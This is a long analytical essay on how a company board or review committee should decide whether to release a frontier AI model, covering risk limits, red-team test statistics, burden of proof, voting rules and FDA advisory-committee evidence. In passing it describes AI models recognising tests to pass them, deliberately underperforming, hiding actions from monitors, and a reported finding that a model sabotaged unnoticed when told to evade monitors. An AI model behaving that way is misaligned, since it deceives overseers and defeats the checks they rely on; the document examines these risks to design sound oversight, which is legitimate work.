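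A good result can fall well short of that. Suppose safe models pass an alignment test 95% of the time, and unsafe models pass it half the time because they recognise that it is a test. A safe model is then only 1.9 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. A pass raises the odds that the model is safe from 19 to 1 to about 36 to 1, which leaves a 2.7% chance that it is unsafe. A second test that the model recognises just as easily would add little evidence.

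The formula assumes refusal is permanent, but a body usually only postpones a release, which makes the limit on *p* stricter. Suppose a model will be useful for a year and the alternative to releasing it now is another month of testing. The delay would forfeit only a twelfth of *B*. If the extra tests would catch every unsafe model and pass every safe one, releasing immediately is better only if *p* is below about 0.08%. If they would catch half the unsafe models, the limit is about 0.17%. Delay has no such advantage if the reviewers would learn nothing from the extra month, so they should ask what management expects to learn from it.

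The risk of releasing an unsafe model also grows with the number of releases. A company that releases ten models a year, each with an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, has a 9.6% chance of releasing at least one unsafe model. To keep that yearly risk below 1%, its board could accept a risk of only about 0.1% per release.

### When the loss is unbounded or disputed

As *L* grows, the limit shrinks towards zero. If a reviewer treats human extinction as an infinite loss, no finite amount of evidence can justify a release that could conceivably lead to extinction, and the formula gives the same result for a careful release as for a reckless one. It may not favour refusal either, since refusing could also carry a tiny chance of extinction, for example by allowing a less careful developer to take the lead.

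Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took a position close to this in late 2026. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they would give up superintelligence altogether if the only way to build it meant that people could no longer decide their own future. That ranks the two outcomes, but a reviewer also needs to know what chance of losing control is small enough to accept. One practical answer is to set a separate, very low cap on the probability of such outcomes and use the formula for harms whose size people can estimate.

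Directors can also disagree about the size of a finite loss. If one puts *L* at 9 times *B* and another at 999 times, their limits are 10% and 0.1%. Both would approve a model with a 0.05% chance of being unsafe and refuse one with a 20% chance. At 2% they would vote differently, and more testing might not help, because they disagree about how bad the harm would be. Averaging their estimates gives a loss of 504 times *B* and a limit of about 0.2%, much closer to the cautious director's limit. Whatever method the board uses, it should settle the loss figure before the results come in, or someone who wants to launch can choose one low enough for the results to justify release.

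How much evidence is enough also depends on whose gains and losses the board counts. A company keeps part of the benefit of a release as revenue, but it cannot lose more than it is worth, so outsiders would bear much of the harm from a very large disaster. If directors counted only the company's own gains and losses, they would set the limit on risk too high. Newman and colleagues argued that private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough", just as food and drug manufacturers are not the only judges of their own products' safety. They wanted governments, academics and civil society to help set the limits. A board could adopt limits set this way and still decide for itself whether each model meets them.

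### What clean tests can establish

Suppose expert testers make 300 attempts to get past a model's safeguards and all of them fail. If every attempt has the same independent probability *q* of success, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *q* is about 0.99%. If the true success rate were higher than that, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of getting this result, so 0.99% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate.

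If every attack attempt in a test fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a rough upper bound on the true success rate. For 300 attempts, the bound is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. A rate of 1% would still give attackers about 100 successes in 10,000 attempts. Testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success to lower the bound to one expected success in 10,000.

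Whether 300 clean attempts are enough for approval depends on what success rate would make the model unsafe. Take the earlier example, in which reviewers start with a 5% chance that the model is unsafe and need to get below 1%. Assume also that a safe model never fails the test. The number of clean attempts they need is as follows:

| Success rate of an unsafe model | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|
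| 1% | about 165 |
| 0.1% | about 1,650 |
| 0.01% | about 16,500 |

If a 1% success rate makes the model unsafe, 300 attempts without a success cut the chance that it is unsafe to about 0.3%. If a rate of 0.1% is already too high, the same 300 attempts cut that chance only to 3.8%, and the board should refuse the release or ask for more tests.

These figures are optimistic because real attackers' attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from each failure and change their approach. Once someone finds a method that works, they can reuse it and publish it, so the first success makes thousands of others more likely. The average success rate therefore matters less than whether a widely usable method exists and how soon someone will find it.

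The testers' own attempts may not be independent either. If the 300 attempts were variations on ten basic ideas, and each idea either works or doesn't, the testers have in effect made only ten trials. The 95% upper bound on the share of such ideas that work is then 26%. The model could also have recognised the testing environment and behaved well throughout, which would make all 300 results unreliable for the same reason. If a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI's framework suggests finding a way to overcome this or using a "conservative upper bound" on what the model might have scored.

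Reviewers can learn more from a limited number of tests by asking for varied ones. Three hundred attempts by several teams using different methods, including some teams that know how the safeguards work, are better evidence than 3,000 automated rewordings of the same request. The report should give the number of distinct methods as well as the number of attempts.

### Confidence in the argument

Tests support particular sub-claims, but the board votes on whether the whole safety case is convincing. Suppose a case needs three sub-claims to all be true. If the reviewers are 95% sure of each and the doubts are independent, they can be only about 86% sure of the conclusion. To keep the total doubt below 1% without assuming independence, they would need to be about 99.7% sure of each.

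A backup can reduce the total doubt in a safety case. Suppose there is a 5% chance that customers can get decisive help with an attack from a model, a 5% chance that the model will start an attack on its own, and a 10% chance that staff will fail to stop an attack in time. If these doubts are independent, the chance that at least one of the protections against these attacks fails and staff fail too is 9.75% × 10%, or just under 1%. But the same weakness could defeat several protections, for instance if the model can hide its actions from the monitors. In the worst case, staff fail whenever another protection has failed, and the total doubt is about 10%. Reviewers should therefore ask what could make the main protection and its backup fail together.

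They also have to allow for mistakes in the argument itself, such as a route to harm that nobody listed. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about very unlikely disasters in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The probability that a model is unsafe has two parts:

P(unsafe) = P(unsafe | sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(unsafe | flawed argument) × P(flawed argument)

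Suppose a safety case puts the chance that a model is unsafe at 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance that the model is unsafe would be 10% with a flawed argument, the total risk is about 0.6%. Most of that comes from the possible flaw. More of the same tests would reduce only the smaller part, so the reviewers might learn more by having an outsider look for routes to harm that the argument missed.

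In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify doubts about a safety case which argued that a model was too weak to help with cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, an established method for building and checking safety cases. They found it hard to put a number on their confidence, although trying to do so could improve the safety case. They proposed a way to decide which doubts to investigate first, and had language models make repeated estimates, as an expert panel would, so that others could reproduce the process. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, particularly if the models all overlook the same problem.

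A review body should treat an estimate such as 0.6% as a summary of judgements and ask for the range behind it. If reasonable changes to the assumptions can put the estimate anywhere from 0.2% to 4%, the evidence does not meet a 1% limit, even though 0.6% is below it.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the result depends on the burden of proof, the rule for which side loses if neither can prove its point. On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, discussed by phone whether to launch *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints. They recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the O-ring temperature on the coldest previous flight.

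NASA managers challenged the engineers' data. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overrode their engineers and recommended the launch. An O-ring seal failed, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission that investigated the accident that he and his colleagues in effect had to prove that the flight was unsafe. In an ordinary flight review, the people who wanted to launch had to prove that it was safe.

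The engineers could not prove that launching in the cold was unsafe with the charts they had prepared in a few hours. The charts concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, and one of those flights had launched in warm weather, so the link with temperature looked weak. The commission compared all the flights and found damage on all four at 63°F or below but only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 0.3% chance that the seven flights with damage included all four cold ones. The evidence for delay was much stronger than it looked that evening, and waiting for a warmer day would have done little harm compared with losing a crew.

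In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's culture expected engineers to back their objections with numbers, and that the managers applied this norm as usual. She rejected the view that they had knowingly broken the rules. Her account makes the case a more useful warning, because a demand for hard data can seem rigorous even when only the objectors have to meet it, and a lack of data then becomes a reason to launch.

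When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it treats the model as if it has. It did this with Astra and, according to Help Net Security, with its models' biology skills in 2025. This only determines which protections the model needs. A review body must apply the same caution when it judges whether those protections work. If reviewers could refuse approval only after finding a working jailbreak, and found none, they would have no usable evidence until an attacker succeeded.

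Placing the burden of proof on management leaves open how strong the proof must be. Semafor summarised Anthropic's earlier policy as a promise to stop training past a threshold unless the company "could be certain" that the AI would be safe. Nobody can be certain of that, so a board that took the phrase literally would refuse every powerful model. Anthropic eventually abandoned its promise to pause, partly because of competition. A requirement that management show a model is safe is more likely to last if management knows what evidence would meet it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training, but did not say how strong.

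### When a rival has already released a comparable model

If anyone can already download a rival's model that is equally good at finding software flaws, attackers will use that one, so withholding a second model prevents little harm and deprives defenders of a tool. The decision rule accounts for this if *L* includes only the harm that the release would add. Suppose a safe release is worth $2 billion and an unsafe one would lead to $200 billion of damage, but three-quarters of that damage would happen anyway through the rival's model. *L* then falls to $50 billion, and the limit rises from about 1% to 3.8%.

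OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases lets the company lower its requirements, but it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group should also consider "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did not attach those conditions to this comparison, so a rival's release could make the same safeguards look sufficient without any announcement that OpenAI had lowered its requirements.

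Suppose five companies each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a disaster. Each can point to the four points from its rivals and argue that its own model adds little. If all five reviewers accept this argument, the public faces a yearly risk of about 5% that nobody decided was acceptable. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival prevents the worst spiral of falling safeguards, because two companies cannot each be more protective than the other. But every company could still lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

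A release may also add more risk than the comparison suggests because it influences other developers. Executives cite competition when explaining their choices. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Jakub Pachocki described an urgency both to advance and to prepare for similar development outside OpenAI. If one company's launch leads a rival to hurry its next model, the first company's reviewers should count some of the added risk.

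The argument that a rival has already released a similar model works much better for misuse than for accidents. An attacker may need only one capable model, so a second may add little risk. But a model that might start an attack on its own adds a separate risk each time someone deploys one. If two such models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total chance is almost 2%, and the rival's release is no reason to accept the second risk.

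Common standards would remove much of the temptation to cite rivals. People Matters reported that Altman and Brockman proposed shared rules under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, so that cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage. For the first threshold, they wanted the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the models. InfoCom noted that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

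Until such rules exist, a review body should consider a rival's release only if the rival's model is available to the same kinds of attackers, an independent tester has confirmed that it is as capable as the model under review, and nobody can withdraw it, as with published weights. Even then, the reviewers should record the total risk alongside the added risk, so that the directors can see how much risk they are being asked to treat as normal.

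### A question for the vote

If management asks "Are there any objections to launch?", the burden falls on the objectors. "Is the model safe?" leaves out the users, the safeguards and the acceptable level of doubt. A better question is:

> Has management shown that offering this version to these users with these safeguards for the next six months would carry a probability of severe harm below the limit we set before testing?

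The body should agree on four rules for answering it:

- Members count their doubts about the tests and the argument as part of the probability.
- They do not count improvement over an earlier model as proof that the risk is acceptable.
- They may consider a rival's release only for misuse, and only on the conditions the body has adopted.
- A member who cannot tell whether the probability is below the limit answers no.

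The board should separately ask whether management has left out any safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Otherwise, management could stop improving safeguards once a model was just within the limit.

The September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra is a hard case for this wording. The model was at the Critical level, so a failure could be very serious, but the model could also help defenders find and repair flaws. Suppose the limit was 1% and a director had only OpenAI's published evidence. The public version refused 91.5% of the testers' prompts, so if attackers used similar prompts, it would fail to refuse 850 in every 10,000. To judge whether the release met the limit, the director would also need to know how many of those 850 requests the classifiers and monitors stopped, and how many of the rest could lead to severe harm.

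The comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol would not fill that gap. The director would also have to consider the finding that Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed when testers told it to evade its monitors. This weakens any claim that staff would catch Astra if it evaded monitors on its own, though it does not show that Astra would do so. The director would have to answer no based on the published evidence alone, but OpenAI's reviewers may have seen further results that justified a yes.

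The answer could differ for the small group of testers who received the advanced cyber functions. Identity checks and close supervision would reduce the risk of misuse, and defenders would still get some of the benefit. The director would still need evidence that the model would not act dangerously on its own, because a trustworthy user does not prevent that. The restricted release would also strengthen the case for delaying the public version, because less benefit would be lost during the delay.

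Two directors could read the full file and still disagree, with one putting the probability at 0.5% and the other at 3%. They could then compare their estimates for each sub-claim. If the gap came mainly from different estimates of how often the classifiers miss requests that get past the model's refusals, they could ask for a test of that rate before voting.

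## How votes are counted and what happens in doubt

If the directors still disagree after seeing the new test, their committee needs a rule for combining their answers into one decision. None of the seven developers' frameworks includes such a rule, although the choice of rule can affect the result as much as the evidence does.

### How many yes votes a release needs

Take a committee of four. Each member votes yes on an unsafe model with probability 0.3 and on a safe one with probability 0.8, and each judges independently of the others. If *p* is the chance of a yes from one member and a release needs *k* yes votes, the chance that the model passes is:

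P(pass) = Σ C(4, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)⁴⁻ʲ, added up from *j* = *k* to 4

C(4, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* members vote yes. With three votes required, an unsafe model passes if exactly three members approve it (4 × 0.3³ × 0.7, or 7.6%) or if all four do (0.3⁴, or 0.8%), for a total probability of 8.4%. The last column of the table assumes, as in the earlier examples, that 5% of the models that reach a vote are unsafe.

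| Yes votes needed | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 34.8% | 97.3% | 1.8% |
| Three | 8.4% | 81.9% | 0.5% |
| Four | 0.8% | 41.0% | 0.1% |

One of these members deciding alone would approve 30% of unsafe models and 80% of safe ones. Requiring three votes out of four would approve fewer unsafe models and more safe ones. Requiring only two would approve more unsafe models than the single member would, so a committee that approves too easily can be more dangerous than one member deciding alone.

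Requiring a unanimous vote almost eliminates false approvals but rejects more than half of the safe models. If an unsafe release does 99 times as much harm as a safe one does good, requiring three votes has a slightly higher expected value than requiring four, and requiring only two does more harm than good.

### Absences, abstentions and ties

A quorum is the number of members who must attend for a decision to count. Delaware's corporation law, which governs many American companies, sets the default quorum for a board committee at a majority of its members and lets a majority of those present act. A company may set stricter rules. Under the defaults, three of the four members could meet and approve a release by two votes to one. An unsafe model would then pass 21.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% if a release always needed three yes votes.

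With a fixed requirement of three yes votes, an absence has the opposite effect. The three who attend must all vote yes, so the board approves only 2.7% of unsafe models, but also only 51.2% of safe ones. The safer design is to fix the number of yes votes and appoint a substitute in advance, so that neither illness nor a deliberate absence changes the standard.

If the committee counts only the votes cast, an undecided director who abstains makes approval easier. If approval requires a fixed number of yes votes, an abstention or an unreturned ballot has the same effect as a no.

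When a member withdraws from a decision because of a conflict of interest (recusal), the committee is also one vote short, and a substitute can vote instead. The rules should specify who decides whether a conflict exists, because management could otherwise use recusal to keep a sceptic out of the vote.

A committee of four can also split evenly. Under the simplest rule, a tie does not count as approval, so approval requires three votes. Some committees instead give the chair a casting vote. In this example, that would raise the pass rates to 21.6% for unsafe models and 89.6% for safe ones, the same as under a majority vote of three members.

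### When members make the same mistake

These figures assume that members make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that a misleading briefing persuades everyone to approve 30% of unsafe models, and that members judge the rest as before. If approval requires three votes, the board approves 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.084, or 35.9%, of unsafe models. Requiring all four votes lowers this only to 30.6%, compared with less than 1% when mistakes were independent.

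The briefing raises each member's rate of false approval from 30% to 51%, which explains part of the increase. But if their errors were independent, four such members would all approve an unsafe model only 6.8% of the time. The rest of the 30.6% arises because their errors are correlated.

If the same kind of briefing also leads the board to approve 30% of safe models unanimously, a stricter rule can make an approval less reassuring. An approved model has a 2.1% chance of being unsafe when three votes are required and a 2.7% chance when four are required. Requiring the fourth vote blocks many safe models on which members differ, but it blocks none of the models approved unanimously because of the briefing.

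The classic argument for group decisions is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* presents it for a choice between two options, decided by majority vote, where the voters are competent and independent. Competent means that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 89.6% of the time, and among eleven, 98.8%. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches 100%.

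*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that independence and competence are in fundamental tension, so a safety committee satisfies one partly at the expense of the other. In the briefing example, once the briefing is held fixed, the members' remaining mistakes may well be independent, but the members are no longer competent on the models where the briefing misleads. Adding directors who read the same file can't bring the rate of false approvals below 30%.

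Correlation does not make voting useless. The political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992) that a majority can still do better than its average member if the votes are correlated weakly enough. For a committee of three, the gain or loss has an exact formula:

majority's accuracy − average member's accuracy = (P(lone dissenter is wrong) − P(lone dissenter is right)) / 3

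If a lone dissenter on a three-member committee is right in 15% of all decisions and wrong in 9%, the majority is two percentage points less reliable than the average member. This could happen if two directors usually rely on management's summary while the third talks to the people who ran the tests. The committee would gain more by having the other two talk to the testers than by requiring another vote.

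### Why unanimity can backfire

The calculation so far assumes that members vote according to their own reading of the evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) considers jurors who also think about when their votes matter. If a conviction must be unanimous, one juror's vote changes the outcome only when all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that, if all the others are voting to convict, they must have seen strong evidence of guilt, and so vote to convict too.

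The same reasoning applies when all four committee members must approve a release. Suppose the members start at even odds and want to approve a model if it is more likely safe than not. Suppose also that a favourable reading has a probability of 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is unsafe. A member whose own reading is unfavourable would put the odds of safety at 2 to 7. But if the other three would approve only on favourable readings, their three yes votes multiply those odds by (0.8/0.3)³, or about 19. The odds of safety become about 5.4 to 1, so the doubter should vote yes.

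If every member with an unfavourable reading always voted yes, a yes vote would carry no information and the reasoning for voting that way would fail. The game has an equilibrium in which these members vote yes about 40% of the time. Unsafe models then pass 11.3% of the time, compared with 0.8% under honest voting, and safe models pass 59.9% of the time. When only three votes are required, honest voting remains the best strategy, and unsafe models pass 8.4% of the time and safe ones 81.9%. Unanimity therefore leads the board to approve more unsafe models and reject more safe ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that unanimity can increase both kinds of mistake quite generally, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person may even rise as the jury grows.

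How much this matters for a release depends on the standard of evidence. With a 5% starting risk and a limit of 1%, a doubter who assumed that the other three had approved on the evidence would put the risk at 0.96%, so close to the limit that members would almost always vote honestly. The danger is greatest when the board requires unanimity but the standard of evidence is lenient, because each member then treats the others as the real safeguard.

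Discussion may remove much of the problem. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* added mistrials and communication between jurors to the model, and found that honest voting then made sense under much broader conditions. If board members share their views of the evidence before the vote, a member with doubts no longer has to infer what the others think.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the theory on groups of three and six people, with and without discussion. Under unanimity, many participants voted to convict when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But the theory fit the groups' decisions less well than it fit individual votes. It still gives boards a good reason to ask members to explain their doubts before voting, though a weaker reason to reject unanimity outright.

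### Voting on the sub-claims or on the whole case

A committee can vote on each part of a safety case or on its conclusion, and the two methods can give opposite results. Suppose a release is safe only if three sub-claims are all true, and each of three members doubts a different one. Each sub-claim passes by two votes to one, but all three members vote against the conclusion that the release is safe.

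| Member | Customers cannot get decisive help with an attack | The model will not start an attack itself | Nobody can steal the weights | Is the release safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Passes 2 to 1 | Passes 2 to 1 | Passes 2 to 1 | Fails 0 to 3 |

If the committee voted only on the three sub-claims and then drew the conclusion from those votes, it would release a model that every member considered unsafe. This is because a different majority supports each sub-claim and no member accepts all three, even though none of them has reasoned badly. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because it arises when several judges decide a case that depends on more than one point of law.

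The argument for voting on the sub-claims is that it records the reasons for the decision. Management learns what to fix, and a later reviewer can test each finding. If three members all voted against release for different reasons, a single vote on release would record only the 3–0 result.

A committee can keep these benefits by recording a vote on every sub-claim but letting only the vote on the conclusion authorise release. In the example, management would learn of three problems, each of which at least one director considered serious enough to stop the launch. The committee must adopt this procedure before it sees the file, because a chair who could choose the method afterwards could use that choice to decide the result.

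### Evidence from drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convenes panels of outside experts to discuss and vote on difficult drug applications, usually in public. The votes are advisory. They show how experts behave under different voting rules, but a company board that meets in private and bears the consequences of its decision may behave differently.

The FDA usually acts as its advisers recommend. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021. Of the 298 votes that could be compared with a later FDA decision, 262 (88%) matched it. BioWorld reported 78% agreement from a study of 376 votes between 2008 and 2015. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found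 85% agreement across 88 meetings. The studies followed decisions for different lengths of time and treated ties differently, so the figures don't establish a trend.

The FDA followed its advisory committees' yes votes more often than their no votes. As of November 2022, it had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that received a yes vote and 20 of the 60 that received a no vote. Many of these 20 approvals came years later, when there may have been new evidence. The median time to approval was 74 days after a yes vote and 700 days after a no vote. A no vote was therefore much more effective at delaying a drug than at keeping it off the market permanently. The agency usually did not reconvene the committee to consider what had changed.

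High agreement doesn't prove that the committees influenced the FDA. Daval and colleagues pointed out that advisers may persuade the agency or predict what it was going to do anyway. The agency might also arrange a committee to favour the decision it wants.

Until 2007, committee members voted aloud, one after another. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member called on said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since August 2007, members have voted simultaneously, usually with electronic buttons, and explained their votes afterwards.

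Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to study whether experts follow one another. They analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions. Votes were unanimous on 48% of questions under sequential voting, compared with 29% under simultaneous voting. Agreement alone could mean that the evidence was clear, so they built a statistical model to separate members' private judgement from the influence of earlier votes. They estimated that about half the members took earlier votes into account, and that about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, in which a member voted against their own reading of the evidence because of earlier votes. Temporary members were more easily influenced than regular ones.

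*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examines 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. After members could no longer hear their colleagues' votes before casting their own, the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%, or to an estimated 32% after adjustment for differences between the meetings. Members also asked one another more questions, spoke for more equal lengths of time and covered a wider range of subjects. The paper attributes about half of the fall in unanimity to this wider discussion. The discussion probably changed because members had to find out what their colleagues thought before the vote.

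The recommendations also seem to have improved. Before the change, 6 of the 70 drugs (8.6%) that the committees recommended and the FDA approved later left the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness, compared with 5 of 145 (3.4%) afterwards. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent safety warning, the share that later received one fell from 32.6% to 8.8%. The committees did not become significantly less willing to recommend approval.

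This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. Every committee switched at the same time, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened otherwise. Later drugs had also been on sale for less time, so problems had fewer years to appear. After a statistical adjustment for this, there were still fewer new boxed warnings, but the fall in withdrawals, of which there were only 11 in total, was not statistically significant.

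Simultaneous ballots don't remove every effect of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on one medical-device panel from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats led them to speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. If members were simply following earlier speakers, later speakers would be in the minority less often, although the study left out unanimous votes, where such herding would be most complete. A chair can easily vary the speaking order. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024) found that deliberation made FDA committees significantly more accurate, but that changing the rules of deliberation or the membership did not consistently improve results.

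The evidence on conflicts of interest is also mixed. The FDA drafted a rule to stop advisory committee members with any financial conflict from voting but dropped it from the final policy, according to the Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Policy Allows Members With Financial Conflicts To Vote*. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found that members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the agency's narrow definition of a conflict, and less likely to under a broader one. Expertise influenced votes more than conflicts did. The members studied were outside experts with ties to drug companies. A director whose shares depend on the launch has a more direct stake, so these weak results are a poor argument against recusing that director.

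### Open ballots, secret ballots and no ballots

In its guidance on voting, the FDA (2008) rejects secret ballots so that the public can connect each opinion with the expert who holds it. Staff read members' names and votes into the record shortly after the ballot. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, list suspicion of collusion between experts and drug companies as one reason for voting openly.

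A secret ballot would protect a director from a chief executive who resents a no vote, but it would also let a director approve a dangerous model without having to explain why. A simultaneous, signed written ballot removes the pressure of earlier votes and keeps directors accountable. If directors fear retaliation, the committee could begin with an anonymous trial ballot. A large gap between the trial and final votes would be a warning that someone had applied pressure, though it could also mean that directors had changed their minds during the discussion.

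The FDA's guidance also recommends that the voting question have few qualifiers and no double negatives, that the chair settle its meaning before anyone votes, and that members receive it in advance with the background papers. Daval and colleagues found that the wording of similar questions had varied substantially, which may have affected the votes.

People now debate whether the FDA's advisory committees should vote at all. In June 2024 the FDA held a public meeting on how it uses the committees. Critics argue that a yes-or-no vote leaves out most of what an expert knows, and that the public and investors then judge the agency by the tally. Members already give advice without voting at some meetings, such as those about trial design.

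The Federation of American Scientists (2024) wanted the FDA to keep the votes, define when committees should hold them and permanently end sequential voting. It favoured a vote at every meeting that reviews a medical product. Committees also meet less often now. Of the drugs the FDA approved, 55% had gone to a committee in 2010 and 6% in 2021, according to the Federation's *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*.

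An advisory body can reasonably skip the vote if its discussion gives the decision-maker what they need. A body whose consent is required for a release needs to vote or take some equally definite action, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it had consented. It should still treat the discussion as its main work and use the vote to record the conclusion.

### The possible outcomes

Five outcomes give a committee enough choice. If it could only vote yes or no, it would have to refuse a model that needed one more safeguard, or approve it and hope that management added the safeguard.

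| Outcome | What management may do | What the committee must record |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Release the model as proposed until the approval expires | The version, users and safeguards that the approval covers |
| Approve with conditions | Release it only while stated conditions hold | How to measure each condition, who checks it and what happens if it fails |
| Limit access | Release it to certain users, or without certain functions | Who qualifies, and what evidence would justify wider access |
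| Defer | Keep the model inside the company for now | The missing evidence, who must produce it and the date of the next vote |
| Refuse | Keep the model inside the company unless it makes a new case | The sub-claims that failed, and what would count as new evidence |

OpenAI limited access in this way to Astra's advanced cyber functions.

Counting is harder when there are more options, because each one may fall short of the votes it needs. For example, one member might want full approval, another conditions, another limited access and another refusal. The committee can rank the options from most to least permissive and assume that each member would accept anything stricter than their first choice. Full approval then has one vote, conditions have two and limited access has three. If three votes are required, the committee limits access. This method works only if the options lie on a single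 scale. A member who thinks the danger comes from the model acting on its own might consider limited access useless, so the chair should ask about such objections before counting.

Deferral is appropriate when a specific test could change the result. It needs a date, or management will have no decision on the model and nobody working to approve it. If a deferral is only advice, the decision-maker may not follow it. FDA advisers voted to delay the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib until results arrived from continuing trials, but the agency approved both before then. The agency did wait for trial results before allowing a new use of pembrolizumab, another cancer drug, against a form of breast cancer, though it did not ask the committee to review them.

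### Checking conditions

Some conditions must be met before launch, such as fixing a known jailbreak. Management should have to prove it has met these before the approval takes effect. Other conditions continue after launch, such as a maximum time for responding to serious alerts. Someone outside the launch team should check both kinds and report directly to the committee.

A condition also needs a test that can detect failure. Suppose a classifier must stop at least 95% of the harmful prompts that get past the model's refusals. If the checker tries 200 such prompts and the classifier stops 190, the score is exactly 95%, but the true rate could be 92%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95%, the checker can accept no more than four misses in 200. This limit assumes the prompts are varied enough to count as independent trials. The committee should specify the number of prompts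 and the permitted misses when it sets the condition.

When a release is approved on a condition, the consequence of failing that condition should be automatic. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on the condition that its maker run another trial. In 2019 the trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 while the agency and the maker disputed its withdrawal. A release committee can avoid such a delay by setting the consequence in advance. For example, it could require management to switch off the model's cyber functions within a day if the classifier fails its test. Management could then ask for a new vote to restore them.

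### When approval lapses and what reopens it

An approval should expire on a fixed date, such as six months after release, and management should have to obtain a new vote before then. An abrupt shutdown would harm customers who depend on the model, so the committee should name a fallback when it approves the release. If the approval lapses, management could return users to an earlier version that is still approved or restrict the model's riskiest functions.

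The board should reopen its decision early if anything triggers a full review, if a condition fails, or if the original file turns out to be wrong or incomplete. Any one member should be able to call the meeting, because calling it takes little effort and a majority may be reluctant to question its own decision.

If a release needs three votes, a 2–2 split before launch blocks it. But if withdrawing the model after launch also needed three votes, the same split would keep it on the market. The two directors who could have prevented the release could not end it, even with stronger evidence. The committee can avoid this by voting on whether the release may continue and again requiring three yes votes.

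Management also needs a way to resubmit a model after a refusal. Daval and colleagues found eight drugs whose approval FDA committees had voted on twice. Six received a no the first time and a yes the second, and the agency approved all eight. A second vote makes sense when a developer has repaired a safeguard or run a missing test. But the vote gives less protection if management can resubmit the same file until it passes. If approval requires three yes votes, an unsafe model has an 8.4% chance of passing in one round and a 23.1% chance of passing at least once in three independent rounds. The committee should accept a resubmission only if management identifies what has changed, and should see the earlier refusals alongside the new case.

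### Recording dissent

A later reader can learn little from a three-to-one tally, because the dissenter may have doubted the jailbreak tests or thought the overall risk limit too high. Each member should write down their risk estimate, the sub-claim they trust least and the evidence that would change their vote. They should do this before seeing the other ballots, so that members of the majority do not rewrite their reasons to match.

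The minority's statement should go into the file unedited, and the people who check the release conditions should receive a copy. If a dissenter feared, for example, that customers would give the model tools that employees never used, the staff who monitor the release will know to check for that first. Directors may write less frankly if they expect the statement to appear in a lawsuit, but a record without the objection would be of little use to the next committee.

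The committee should also review the dissents once it knows how the releases went. If lone dissenters are right more often than wrong, the majority is doing worse than its average member, and the committee should find out what the dissenters knew. A year's releases will usually be too few to tell, so the review should include deferred models and decisions to impose conditions. It should also cover near misses, because a dissenter may have been right about a weakness that no attacker happened to find.

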